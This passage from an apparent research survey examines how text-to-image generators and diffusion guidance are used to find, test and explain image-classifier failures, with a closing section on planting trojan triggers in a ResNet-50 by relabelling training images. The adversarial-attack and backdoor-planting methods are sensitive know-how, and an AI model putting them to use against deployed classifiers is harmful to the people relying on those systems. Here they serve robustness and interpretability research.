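This procedure avoids two problems that affect patches. As in the attack on CLIP, the pictures are not optimised against the classifier. The final rate also comes from new pictures, so a coincidence in the first batch would normally disappear. But the added sentence might consistently cause Imagen to draw something unusual, such as flies on flowers with very furry bodies, and new pictures from Imagen would repeat it.

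### Flies, crayfish and Persian cats

Wiles and colleagues chose three classes at random, picked a wrong answer for each, and generated pictures until the classifier had given that answer 20 times.

| True class and wrong answer | Added sentence | Rate with plain prompt | Rate with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, "bee" | it is on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, "chainlink fence" | it is in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
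| Persian cat, "snow leopard" | the background is green | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |

Each rate is based on 20 errors, which took 9.1 million pictures to collect for the plain Persian cat prompt. Chance does not plausibly explain any of these differences. The smallest, a 14-fold increase for Persian cats, has a 95% interval of about 8-fold to 27-fold. These results establish the differences only for Imagen's pictures.

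The increases for flies (about 500-fold) and crayfish (about 3,700-fold) are so large partly because the plain prompts almost never produced these particular errors. Overall failure rates rose six- to ninefold, for example from 0.48% to 4.11% for flies. On ImageNet's test photographs, the same classifier failed on 8% of flies, 18% of crayfish and 16% of Persian cats. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen's pictures are more typical and conservative than photographs. The classifier's failure rates on Imagen's pictures are therefore poor estimates of how often it fails on photographs, even if the added sentence has a similar effect there.

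The errors also differ in kind. Wiles and colleagues interpret the bee error as over-reliance on the flower, which would be a shortcut. The crayfish pictures do contain a mesh, and the classifier seems unable to determine whether the mesh or the animal is the main subject.

### Thirty images at a time

To test whether the errors came from Imagen, the researchers gave the fly and crayfish prompts to two other generators, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and made 30 pictures from each prompt. They then used Google Image Search to find 30 photographs for each of four queries: "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net".

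Fisher's exact test shows how much such small counts can support. With DALL-E 2, the classifier answered "bee" for none of the 30 plain flies and nine of the 30 flies on flowers. If the flower made no difference, the nine errors would be scattered at random over the 60 pictures. The chance that all nine would land in the flower group is

C(30, 9) / C(60, 9) ≈ 0.00097

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Doubling this to allow for an equally extreme result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.002. The same calculation for the other checks gives the following.

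| Source | Error counted | Plain prompt | With flower or net | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Fly, "bee" | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.002 |
| DALL-E 2 | Crayfish, "chainlink fence" | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion | Fly, any failure | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | Crayfish, any failure | 4 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 0.002 |
| Google photographs | Fly, "bee" | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.49 |
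| Google photographs | Crayfish, "chainlink fence" | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |

The link between flowers and "bee" clearly holds for DALL-E 2, so it isn't peculiar to Imagen. The Stable Diffusion images don't support it. The classifier failed on only two of those showing flies on flowers, so it mistook at most two for bees, compared with nine for DALL-E 2. The photographs are inconclusive. Two errors in 30 could easily be chance, but even if the classifier mistook 10% of all photographed flies on flowers for bees, a sample of 30 would contain two or fewer such errors about 41% of the time.

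A net clearly makes the classifier fail more often on Stable Diffusion's pictures of crayfish, though this counts every wrong answer, not just "chainlink fence". The two fence results, from DALL-E 2's pictures and from photographs, are convincing only together. If nets made no difference in either, the chance that all eight fence errors would fall on the net side is 0.056 × 0.056, or about 0.003, which doubles to 0.006. Combining the two photograph tests in the same way gives p ≈ 0.03. This is moderate evidence that at least one of the two sentences describes a real weakness on photographs, and most of it comes from the nets.

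An effect can have the same direction across generators but differ widely in size. When Wiles and colleagues repeated the Imagen experiment ten times and counted only the classifier's first answer, the classifier mistook 0.58% of flies on flowers for bees. With DALL-E 2 the figure was 30%. The classifier got 12 of DALL-E 2's 30 flies wrong even without flowers. Adding the flower raised this only to 16, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.44), but nine of the 16 wrong answers were now "bee". The flower's clearest effect in DALL-E 2's pictures was therefore on which wrong answer the classifier gave.

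None of these tests shows that the flower itself causes the error. They compare pictures of flies on flowers with those of other flies, and the insects may differ too. Many hoverflies, which are true flies, feed at flowers and look like bees. A search for "fly on flower" will find some of them, and a generator trained on such photographs may draw them. The classifier could then be reacting to the insect in both photographs and generated pictures. Editing the flower out of a photograph while keeping the same fly would test whether the flower or the insect causes the error.

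Wiles and colleagues ran none of these checks on the Persian cat error. They chose the fly and crayfish errors because those were more frequent. At a rate of 0.0032%, a set of 30 pictures would have about one chance in 1,000 of containing a cat misclassified as a "snow leopard". The appendix doesn't include these checks either, so the only evidence for the Persian cat error comes from Imagen's pictures.

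The important feature may be the outdoor setting rather than the color green. Wiles and colleagues noticed that mistakes involving wild animals became more common when the cat was outdoors. When they asked for a Persian cat walking in snow, "snow leopard" answers rose to 0.016%, five times the rate for green backgrounds, and failures of all kinds reached 8.15%. They cite the automatic search's failure to find this stronger cue as an example of the generator's limited coverage.

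### Thirty-six more pairs, tested on photographs

The appendix reports a larger check on natural images. Wiles and colleagues ran the search on 36 more pairs of true class and wrong answer, this time counting only the classifier's top prediction. They entered the plain and extended prompts into Google Image Search, downloaded the first 100 images for each, and tested five ResNet-50s on them. Only six pairs produced any of the expected errors.

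| True class and wrong answer | Added description | Imagen, plain → extended | Photographs, plain → extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, "hummingbird" | flying | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
| Jeep, "snowplow" | parked in the snow | 0.30% → 17.86% | 5.84% → 21.89% |
| African chameleon, "agama" | orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.70% → 4.35% |
| Lighthouse, "submarine" | on a small island at the horizon | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.38% → 2.68% |
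| Lighter, "candle" | with a flame | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |
| Scorpion, "crayfish" | on a person's hand | 0.0042% → 0.13% | 0.21% → 0.67% |

These figures allow a rough comparison of E_gen and E_nat. For robins, flight raised the error rate by about 7 percentage points in Imagen's pictures and 9 in photographs. Because the baselines differ, the same increases multiplied the error rate by more than 2,000 in Imagen's pictures and by nine in photographs. For jeeps, the effects are also similar, at 18 points in Imagen's pictures and 16 in photographs. They differ much more for lighters, at 36 and 2 points, and for lighthouses, at 12 and 2.

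The reported standard deviations measure variation between the five networks, which were all tested on the same photographs, so they don't include variation from which photographs Google returned. Treating the average rates as counts out of 100 gives p ≈ 0.002 for jeeps and 0.01 for robins, while the other four differences are well within chance. Because 36 pairs were tested, a single p of 0.01 is weak evidence. But all six changes were in the predicted direction, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 64. The photographs were downloaded automatically, so some of the jeeps may have had a plough attached.

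The other 30 pairs produced no errors of the predicted kind in photographs, with or without the added description. Wiles and colleagues presume that 100 photographs were too few. This is reasonable for 18 of the pairs, because the error was rare even in Imagen's pictures. For instance, the classifier labeled a banana floating against a black background "toucan" only 0.047% of the time.

It can't explain the most frequent errors. In Imagen's pictures, the classifier mistook 75% of white envelopes with a red dot for ping-pong balls, and 42% of white, fluffy feather boas for Maltese dogs. Six of the 30 pairs had error rates above 10%. At those rates, the classifier would have made about 179 errors on the 600 photographs for these six pairs, but it made none. Even at 12.5%, the lowest of the six rates, the chance of finding no errors in 100 photographs is less than two in a million.

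Something therefore differed between Imagen's pictures and the photographs. Google may not have returned envelopes with red dots, in which case the check didn't test the association. Imagen may have drawn something that people would also take for a ping-pong ball or a dog. Or the finding may be a generator artifact. Inspecting both sets of images would probably show which explanation fits each pair.

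### Failures that carry over to other classifiers

Wiles and colleagues also tested whether other classifiers made the same mistakes. They captioned 7,500 images from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers find difficult, and used Imagen to generate up to 1,000 pictures from each caption. They kept 12,332 pictures that their ResNet-50 misclassified. A second ResNet-50, which differed only in its random seed, failed on 78% of these. Two vision transformers, which have a different architecture, failed on 59% and 54%. These three networks failed on only 10%, 6% and 6% of ImageNet's test photographs.

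The 78% transfer rate rules out accidents in one network's training as the cause of most of the failures. It doesn't rule out a generator artifact, because both networks were tested on the same generated pictures. If Imagen gave flies a yellow fringe that real flies lack, any network that had learned from ImageNet to associate yellow fringes with bees would fail on the same pictures. Transfer could reach 100%, and the errors would still disappear with a perfect generator. Testing more classifiers with the same generator therefore gives more measurements of E_gen but doesn't measure E_nat.

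Networks of this type can pick up features specific to a generator. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 learned to identify which generator had made a picture almost perfectly, and blurring the pictures did not lower its accuracy. It still reached 99.43% after the researchers cut the pictures into small squares and shuffled them, and over 99% after they passed every picture through the same VAE. The cues therefore include more than overall layout or the fine traces left by one decoder. An object classifier may ignore most of these cues, but two classifiers trained on the same photographs would probably ignore the same ones.

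Failures caused by a wrongly drawn object also transfer, since every competent classifier will "fail" on a picture that shows something else. The most robust classifier in the comparison, a transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, failed on only 34% of the 12,332 pictures. For the other 66%, the true class was among its top three answers, which would seldom happen if the picture didn't show it. Wrong drawings can therefore account for about a third of the collection at most.

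Disagreement between classifiers is more informative here. The ResNet-50 classified 0.72% of Imagen's pictures of flies on flowers as bees, compared with 0.023% for one transformer and 0.0027% for a stronger one. All three received pictures from the same generator and prompt, so the difference must come mostly from the classifiers. The ResNet-50 has a weakness that the others largely lack, though it could be limited to Imagen's pictures of flies.

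Wiles and colleagues searched the training photographs for the source of some errors. One transformer had labelled a generated mushroom "snail". The ten ImageNet training photographs that this type of network represented most similarly to the generated picture were all of snails, and they had visual details in common with it, such as a human hand. The nearest mushroom photographs had no hands. This makes a shortcut plausible, but the test is partly circular because the network's own features determined which photographs counted as similar. A picture that it classifies as a snail will tend to have snails as neighbours whatever caused the error.

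Retraining gave an equally ambiguous result. After a transformer was trained on data that included some of the generated failures, its accuracy on other generated failures rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.6% to 82.1%. The model may have unlearned shortcuts that rarely matter for ImageNet's test photographs, or it may have adapted to how Imagen depicts objects.

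Some evidence suggests that errors on generated pictures usually reflect errors on real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes an experiment with four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, in which generators recreated real photographs from captions. The researchers trained 90 classifiers for each generator, using only generated pictures. Within each generator, the classifiers' error rates on generated and real test pictures were closely related, with one accounting for up to 92% of the variation in the other (r² = 0.92). But unlike the ResNet-50, these classifiers had learned from generated pictures. A relationship between overall error rates also doesn't show whether a particular error, such as mistaking an envelope for a ping-pong ball, occurs on both kinds of picture.

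### Blue crayfish and wrong objects

A generator can distort a search by what it draws and by how often it draws it. For a class y, the overall failure rate is

sum over circumstances c of [ share of pictures of y that show c ] × [ failure rate on those pictures ]

and the generator affects both factors. Wiles and colleagues looked through 100 pictures that Imagen had drawn from the plain crayfish prompt and estimated that 9% contained a blue crayfish. In nature, about one crayfish in 10,000 turns blue. If a classifier failed on 20% of blue crayfish, an invented figure, they would add 1.8 percentage points to the failure rate on Imagen's pictures and 0.002 points to the rate for crayfish as they occur in nature. The search would find this error quickly and make it look common, even though the error would be real for any blue crayfish that came along.

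Nature may be the wrong standard of comparison, however. People are more likely to photograph a blue crayfish than a brown one, and Wiles and colleagues say that models like Imagen mirror the images and captions on the web. Imagen may therefore generate blue crayfish about as often as they appear in photographs. Counting them in a sample of web photographs would show how much of the excess over nature comes from Imagen itself.

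Wrong drawings inflate the failure count, which matters most when the classifier rarely fails. In a check of 2,000 pictures from 200 classes, 3.95% didn't show the class in the prompt. In 1.45%, the object didn't even belong to the right WordNet family, as when Imagen drew a maraca instead of an ocarina. That 1.45% is an average across classes, and Imagen got only one class, the porcupine, systematically wrong. The average is three times the classifier's failure rate on plain flies, so Imagen must have drawn flies more reliably than the average class.

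### Later searches with prompts

Generating 9.1 million pictures to measure one rate takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* describes a method that uses the results so far to choose which combination of attributes to generate next. This can find failures with fewer pictures, but it doesn't show whether the failures come from the classifier or the generator.

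Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automated hypothesis formation in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent, built from a language model, proposes an attribute that a vision model might rely on, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises its conclusion if the scores don't fit. It concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The agent can look up and edit the ImageNet photographs with the highest scores, so its hypotheses may start from real images. But the final score for each description comes from 20 newly generated pictures, ten expected to score high and ten expected to score low, so an association that exists only in generated pictures could pass the test.

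Li and colleagues tested the effect of generator bias using a tie detector they had built to respond more strongly when a man wears the tie. Whenever the agent asked for a picture of "a person", they changed the request to "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases and to "a woman" in the rest. The agent found the right attribute every time, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. If nearly all of a generator's pictures of people in ties show men, there are few pictures of women to compare them with, so the bias can hide a real shortcut as well as suggest a false one.

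Entanglement can mislead these searches too. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, tested this with two simple programs that draw coloured shapes. One program varied every factor independently. In the other, changing an object's style also changed its size, by +30% for "rough" and −21% for "sketchy". Sarkar used the F statistic, which is larger when a network's errors depend more on a factor. With the second program, F rose from 2.4 to 7.1 for style and fell from 11.4 to 3.6 for size, so an analyst would have blamed style for part of the effect of size. Sarkar notes that diffusion models separate factors less cleanly than such programs and still need testing.

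Photographs play a much larger part in a search by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*. Their targets were three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and the error was to answer "yes" when asked whether an absent object was visible. For each of 380 objects, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might cause the error. The researchers turned each description into a picture with a fast diffusion model and adjusted that model's inputs C to minimise

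L(C) = −log p("yes" | g(C)) − log(1 − p_det(g(C)))

Here g(C) is the picture, and p_det is a separate object detector's confidence that the picture contains the object. The first term rewards pictures that mislead the target, and the second penalises pictures that contain the object.

Augustin and colleagues then used each generated picture only as a search query, retrieving the 20 most similar images from ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. They kept those for which the target answered "yes" but the detector found no object, and looked for 50 more images similar to each of these. They counted a failure only if it occurred in existing web images. Together with a version that searched directly with the written descriptions, this produced more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 groups. One model reported a leopard in photographs of beads and a bathtub in photographs of bath bombs.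 Not every image is a photograph, since some groups contain cartoons or scenes from video games.

The researchers checked by eye ten images per object from one model's results. The object was present in 5.2% of them and debatable in 7.8%, so about 87% were clear errors. Other vision-language models made the same errors on an average of 11% to 60% of the images. These are existing web images, so the diffusion model that supplied the queries can't have put a shared artifact into them.

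*DASH* also includes a comparison that the SNAFUE study lacked. For PaliGemma, searching with written descriptions that were not optimised against the target found 99,300 misleading images, while searching with optimised pictures found 221,700. For the other two models, the increase was 55% and 70%. The generator therefore seems to help, although part of the gain may come from searching with a picture instead of text. Searching with the unoptimised pictures would measure that part.

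The size of the image collection also mattered. Augustin and colleagues took examples of PaliGemma's errors, such as baobab trees that it accepted as sausages, and looked for the most similar images in two standard datasets of 80,000 and 1.7 million images. None of the matches misled the model. SNAFUE had far fewer pictures to choose from than *DASH*, which may explain some of its failures. But *DASH* can't show how often a generated failure has no real counterpart, because the search discards queries that lead to no misleading web images, and Augustin and colleagues don't report how many of the successfully optimised pictures were discarded for this reason.

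## Diffusion images on which two classifiers disagree

*DASH* turns a description into a misleading picture with a method from an earlier study by the same researchers, *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023). *DiG-IN* uses a classifier's gradients to steer Stable Diffusion, so nobody has to describe the failure beforehand. It searches for pictures that one classifier confidently assigns to a class and another does not. Comparing two classifiers rules out some of the generator's faults, but not those that affect only the target classifier. The gradients can also add a fault of this kind by introducing noise that people don't notice.

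### From the classifier's score back to the starting latent

In Stable Diffusion, z_T is the latent of pure noise at the start, and C is the encoding of the text prompt. At each of T steps a network estimates the remaining noise, ε, from the current latent and C. The generator uses this estimate to guess the finished latent,

ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) ε) / √α_t

and then mixes a little less noise back in:

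z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} ẑ_0 + √(1 − α_{t−1}) ε

The fixed numbers α_t set the noise level of each step, and the decoder turns the final latent z_0 into the picture x.

This version of the procedure, DDIM, adds no fresh randomness along the way, so the same z_T and C always give the same picture. A program can therefore work out how a small change to either of them would change the objective S. By the chain rule,

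∂S/∂z_T = ∂S/∂x · ∂x/∂z_0 · ∂z_0/∂z_1 · … · ∂z_{T−1}/∂z_T

Augustin and colleagues started from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name, and adjusted the inputs 15 times, using 25 denoising steps. They let the prompt's encoding differ at each denoising step. They also adjusted the encoding of the empty prompt. Stable Diffusion strengthens the real prompt's effect by contrasting it with the empty one.

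The search mostly changes these encodings, which specify what the generator should draw. With the study's step sizes, each number in the starting latent can change by only about 0.004 in total, compared with a standard deviation of 1, while each number in the encodings can change by about 100 times as much. The adjusted encoding need not match any sentence, so the search can reach pictures that nobody thought to describe.

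### What a second classifier cancels

For a class y, the search maximises

p_f(y|x) − p_g(y|x)

where p_f(y|x) is the target classifier's score for y and p_g(y|x) is the score from a second classifier, g. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Stable Diffusion draws a waffle and sometimes makes its grid unnaturally even.

| Picture | Score from f | Score from g | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waffle drawn correctly | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
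| Even grid that raises both scores by 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Even grid that raises only f's score by 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The search gains 0.40 from a fault that raises only f's score, but nothing from one that raises both scores by the same amount. Equal increases in log-odds may not cancel. If the even grid adds 2 to the log-odds in both networks, a score of 0.50 rises to 0.88 but a score of 0.02 rises only to 0.13, so the search still gains 0.27.

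Real shortcuts also cancel out when both classifiers share them, so the objective steers the search away from images that reveal them. When Augustin and colleagues tested photographs of waffles, some kinds of waffle also received a high "waffle iron" score from the second classifier, probably because waffles and waffle irons appear together in ImageNet.

A large difference also doesn't show which classifier is wrong. In one comparison, f was an adversarially robust vision transformer, trained partly on adversarial images, and g was a standard one. The search kept the shapes of the objects but gave them smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The robust network still recognised them, while the standard network's score fell to zero. With the roles reversed, the pictures gained texture and their shapes changed considerably. This fits earlier evidence that robust networks rely more on shape. Between two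 ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the differences were subtler. Both were wrong about empty wine glasses, which one labelled "goblet" and the other "red wine".

### Four errors of a CLIP classifier

The best-supported findings concern a CLIP model used "zero-shot", meaning without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. It compares a picture with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and picks the best match. The second classifier was a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet.

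| Content of the generated picture | CLIP's answer | Result of the search for photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Waffles | "waffle iron" | Same error, but some waffles also mislead the ConvNeXt |
| Stone arch bridge | "steel arch bridge" | "Many" confirming images |
| Spoon on a wooden table | "wooden spoon" | "Many" confirming images |
| The words "space bar" against outer space | "space bar" | "Only few" images that fit |

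Each picture matches some of the words in the class name but doesn't show the object. Only the bridge has a correct label among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because stone arch bridges belong under "viaduct". There is no class for waffles, so "waffle iron" may be the nearest label available.

The photographs came from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web images. Augustin and colleagues entered descriptions such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table" into a search tool and tested images it returned. They don't say how many they tested or what share CLIP got wrong, so the results show that the errors occur in existing images but not how often.

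The way they chose the images also makes confirmation more likely. The search tool uses CLIP to rank images by how well they match the query, and an image that CLIP matches strongly with "spoon" and "wooden table" is likely to match "wooden spoon" as well. Photographs from a source that doesn't use CLIP for ranking would give a fairer estimate. The generator isn't independent of the target either, because Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder for its prompts and both models were trained on LAION images.

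The CLIP classifier labelled seven of the 50 "viaduct" photographs in ImageNet's validation set "steel arch bridge", an error rate of 14% with a 95% interval of about 7% to 26%. Neither the generator nor the search tool was used to choose these photographs, so the error is well established. To find out why it happens, Augustin and colleagues edited misclassified viaducts with Stable Diffusion until CLIP classified them correctly. The edits changed the shape of the arch, which suggests that CLIP separates the two classes by shape rather than by material. This explanation still depends on generated changes.

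All four errors also appeared when a vision transformer replaced the ConvNeXt as the second classifier, so they don't come from a peculiarity of the ConvNeXt. But this swap can't expose a fault that affects only CLIP, because that fault stays in the difference whichever second classifier is used.

### Sand and the fiddler crab

The same method can also edit an image to raise or lower a single neuron's activation. Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi had labelled neuron 870 of an ImageNet ResNet-50 as spurious for "fiddler crab", meaning that it responds to something other than the animal. Augustin and colleagues started with a test photograph of a fiddler crab and penalised changes to the crab but not to the background. Raising the neuron's activation strengthened the sandy background, and lowering it removed the sand. The score for "fiddler crab" changed greatly with the activation, though the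 crab barely changed.

Augustin and colleagues also measured how much of the activation in the edited pictures came from outside the crab. The share was 86% for neuron 870 and 50% for a neuron that Singla and Feizi had linked to the crab itself. Augustin and colleagues note that the penalty inflates both figures by pushing changes into the background, so the difference between them is more informative. Comparing photographs of fiddler crabs on sand and on other surfaces would test the shortcut without any generated sand.

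### Noise from an ordinary classifier's gradient

A fault that affects only f may not be visible. Much of the evidence comes from work on visual counterfactual explanations, which edit a photograph as little as possible to change the classifier's answer, for example from "ladybug" to "weevil". The features that change are supposed to show what the classifier uses. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) added the classifier's gradient to the picture at every denoising step. When the target was an ordinary Swin transformer, the score for "weevil" reached 0.99 but the ladybug hardly changed. With a robust classifier, the ladybug visibly became a weevil.

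*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) suggests an explanation. The diffusion model pulls the picture towards natural images, while the gradient pulls it towards the nearest picture that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. For an ordinary classifier, the change needed to reach that picture is often imperceptible. The two pulls together can therefore produce a realistic picture with a little adversarial noise, which has the same role as a hidden motif in a GAN patch.

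Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues dealt with this by adding a robust classifier as a helper. If v is the direction of the target's gradient and w that of the helper's, they replaced w, whenever the angle between the two exceeded a limit α, with a direction proportional to

u = cos(α) v + sin(α) w⊥

where w⊥ is the direction of the part of w at right angles to v. Because u is within α of the target's gradient, a small step along it still raises the target's score. The helper supplies a direction that changes the picture in ways people can interpret.

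This makes it hard to say which network the explanation describes. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients while editing 100 images, and it exceeded 60° in about 97.7% of cases. Two directions in a space with 196,608 dimensions, one for each colour value in the image, are nearly always close to perpendicular. With a 30° limit, u then contains 0.87 of the target's direction and 0.5 of the helper's. The target's part can raise the score through noise while the helper's part produces the weevil. Farid and colleagues found that the edits looked much the same when they left the target out.

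*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes an even stricter test, in which the target classifier was random. Its gradients carried no information about any class, so the meaningful changes that the method still produced must have come from the helper. A person looking at those images would have named features that the target had never learned.

There was a reason to use the helper, though. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that an ordinary classifier's gradient could make the generator remove lesions from pictures of diseased eyes, but the lesions it added to healthy ones were hardly noticeable.

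Farid and colleagues replaced the helper with a filter. A diffusion model's noise estimate changes when it is given a class name, which indicates what the model associates with that class. The filter keeps the target classifier's gradient only where it points in a similar direction to this change. The share of edits that produced the intended answer fell from 98.4% without the filter to 83.1% with it, so some of the unfiltered successes may have relied on noise. The filter could also discard a real shortcut. For example, if a classifier associates awnings with taxis but the diffusion model does not, the filter would tend to block the awning.

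### Testing the noise and the visible change separately

Suppose an edit gives a ladybug a weevil's snout and also adds noise. These invented scores for "weevil" show why we can't tell from the finished picture which change affected the classifier.

| Picture | Without the noise | With the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original ladybug | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Ladybug with a snout | 0.06 | 0.97 |

The noise alone adds 0.91 to the score and the snout alone adds 0.05, but someone who saw only the picture that scored 0.97 would attribute the score to the snout.

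A researcher can look for noise by generating the picture twice from the same starting latent, once with the gradient and once without. Collins and colleagues did this for an earlier form of guidance and found that the two pictures barely differed, although the classifier got only the guided one wrong. If there is also a visible change, a researcher could add only the fine-grained part of the difference to the unguided picture and see whether the classification changes.

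Cropping, shifting or blurring a finished picture should weaken the noise more than the snout. Augustin and colleagues used a similar idea during the search, averaging the objective over 16 random crops of each picture, with a little random noise added to every crop. In one example, which aimed to change a house finch into a goldfinch, the plain gradient was scattered over the whole picture, but the averaged gradient was concentrated on the bird. Like the distortions applied to GAN patches, this averaging makes noise less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a test afterwards should use distortions that the search did not.

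Removing the noise entirely requires a new image of the visible feature. A generator can make one from a caption, without gradients, as Wiles and colleagues did for flies on flowers. Using photographs instead also removes any effect of how the generator renders images.

Farid and colleagues took photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified and edited them until it classified them correctly. The edits suggested that the network fails on young bald eagles because they lack white heads, mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas, and confuses closed-toe sandals with running shoes. To check this, they collected 50 images of each kind from the internet. The network misclassified 88% of the eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals.

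The eagle result is hard to dismiss, since a ResNet-50 misclassifies only about a quarter of ImageNet's photographs overall. The sandal result is less clear, because some classes are difficult for the model anyway. Farid and colleagues give no matching error rates for adult eagles, plain spoons or open sandals, which would show how much the named feature adds.

Gradient-guided pictures can also lead to real failures that a person would probably not guess. In *DASH*, Augustin and colleagues looked for images in which one vision-language model wrongly reported a dam. Written descriptions led to 84 web images in four groups, mostly of waterfalls and other water. Optimised pictures, used only as search queries, led to 186 images in ten groups, including orange leaves, bare feet, a park bench and cartoon frogs.

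### Recent attacks that aim to look natural

*NatADiff* aims to make a diffusion model produce "natural" adversarial examples, which resemble the unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. Collins and colleagues argue that such photographs often contain features of the wrong class. They therefore gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the true class name and, with a weight of 0.2, a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". They averaged the classifier's gradient over transformed copies of the picture to suppress noise. They also repeatedly added and removed noise during generation so the diffusion model could repair damage to the picture.

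They generated 2,000 images in each run and counted every wrong classification as a success. The results below are for attacks that used a ResNet-50's gradient and allowed any wrong class.

| Images | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Photographs with small pixel changes (PGD) | 99.4% | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Diffusion with plain classifier guidance | 99.9% | 42.5% | 29.7% |
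| *NatADiff* | 99.3% | 68.3% | 45.3% |

The pixel changes almost always fool the network they target but have little or no effect on the others. Transfer is therefore a useful test for this kind of noise, although it can't detect a drawing fault that misleads every classifier. By this test, *NatADiff*'s pictures contain more than noise fitted to the ResNet-50.

The figures for plain guidance are puzzling. According to Collins and colleagues, its pictures differ from unguided ones by little more than a small perturbation, which should hardly transfer to other classifiers. But when ViT-H supplied the gradient and the wrong class was chosen at random, each of the other eight classifiers misclassified between 31.9% and 36.0% of the pictures. Such similar rates suggest a common cause in the pictures. Stable Diffusion may often have drawn the requested class badly, or not at all, even before the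 attack. The main comparison doesn't include an error rate for unguided pictures from the same generator, so it doesn't show how much of *NatADiff*'s transfer comes from the attack.

Collins and colleagues say that a generator artifact, visible damage to the images, inflated the success rate of their attacks on ViT-H with random target classes. They also kept the weight of the double prompt low because higher values sometimes made the generator draw the wrong class.

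Their evidence that the pictures resemble natural errors is a realism score, the Fréchet inception distance between their pictures and ImageNet-A. This distance compares the average features of two sets of images and how those features vary, and a lower value means that the sets are more alike. With the ResNet-50 and random target classes, *NatADiff* scored 77.3 and plain guidance 92.4. In the version that transferred better, which allowed any wrong class, *NatADiff* scored 95.9, slightly worse than plain guidance at 92.7 and ordinary photographs at 94.7. Because the distance compares whole sets, even a low one would not show that a photographed burger with some feature of a banana misleads the classifier. The study's main experiments do not test this.

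Other recent attacks have goals that don't require a photograph test. *ScoreAdv* (2025) adds a perturbation from the target's gradient at each diffusion step, much as the early counterfactual methods did. *IDATA* (2026) describes attacks that start with a photograph, adjust its latent and count as successful if they mislead an unseen classifier with a different structure. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) credits DiffAttack, an earlier attack of this type, with changes that are hard to perceive and transfer well. An attacker wants both properties, but if people can't perceive a change, they can't name the feature or look for it in photographs. DiffAttack also shows that working through a diffusion model's latent doesn't guarantee a visible change.

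*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) notes that transfer attacks such as *NatADiff* depend on how closely the network supplying the gradient resembles the one under attack. Its method queries the target classifier directly and uses the outputs to adjust both the latent and the conditioning. This ties the result more closely to the target, but the images still come from a single diffusion model.

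## Searches of networks with a known, planted association

In the experiments described so far, researchers had to decide after the search whether an association was real. When a photograph did not reproduce the effect of a generated patch, either the patch was misleading or the photograph was a poor test of it, and the data seldom showed which. Planting an association removes this doubt for one feature and one class. Researchers train a network to label pictures that contain a fork "cicada", confirm on photographs that it does so, and then check whether a search for "cicada" produces forks.

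The earlier patch experiments left open the possibility that BigGAN and the classifier had both learned the association from ImageNet. Planting an association also rules this out, because nothing in ImageNet links forks to cicadas. If the search produces forks, the information almost certainly came from the classifier.

### Relabelling a small share of the images

In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the *Red Teaming* study, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in one ResNet-50. They drew the target classes at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and chose triggers that most people would recognise. They then trained the network for two more epochs on data that included a small share of mislabelled images.

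For the four patch trojans, the researchers pasted a small picture, such as a smiley face, into one training image in 3,000 and changed the label to the target class. They varied the patch's colours, added noise and blurred its edges so that the network could not just learn to detect a sharp border. For the four style trojans, they redrew one image in 3,000 in the style of another picture, such as a close-up of elephant skin. For the four natural-feature trojans, they changed labels but no pixels. For example, they used a detector to find photographs that already contained a fork, and relabelled about one image in 1,500 as "cicada". Natural-feature trojans are the closest of the three types to ordinary shortcuts, because they work through objects in unaltered photographs.

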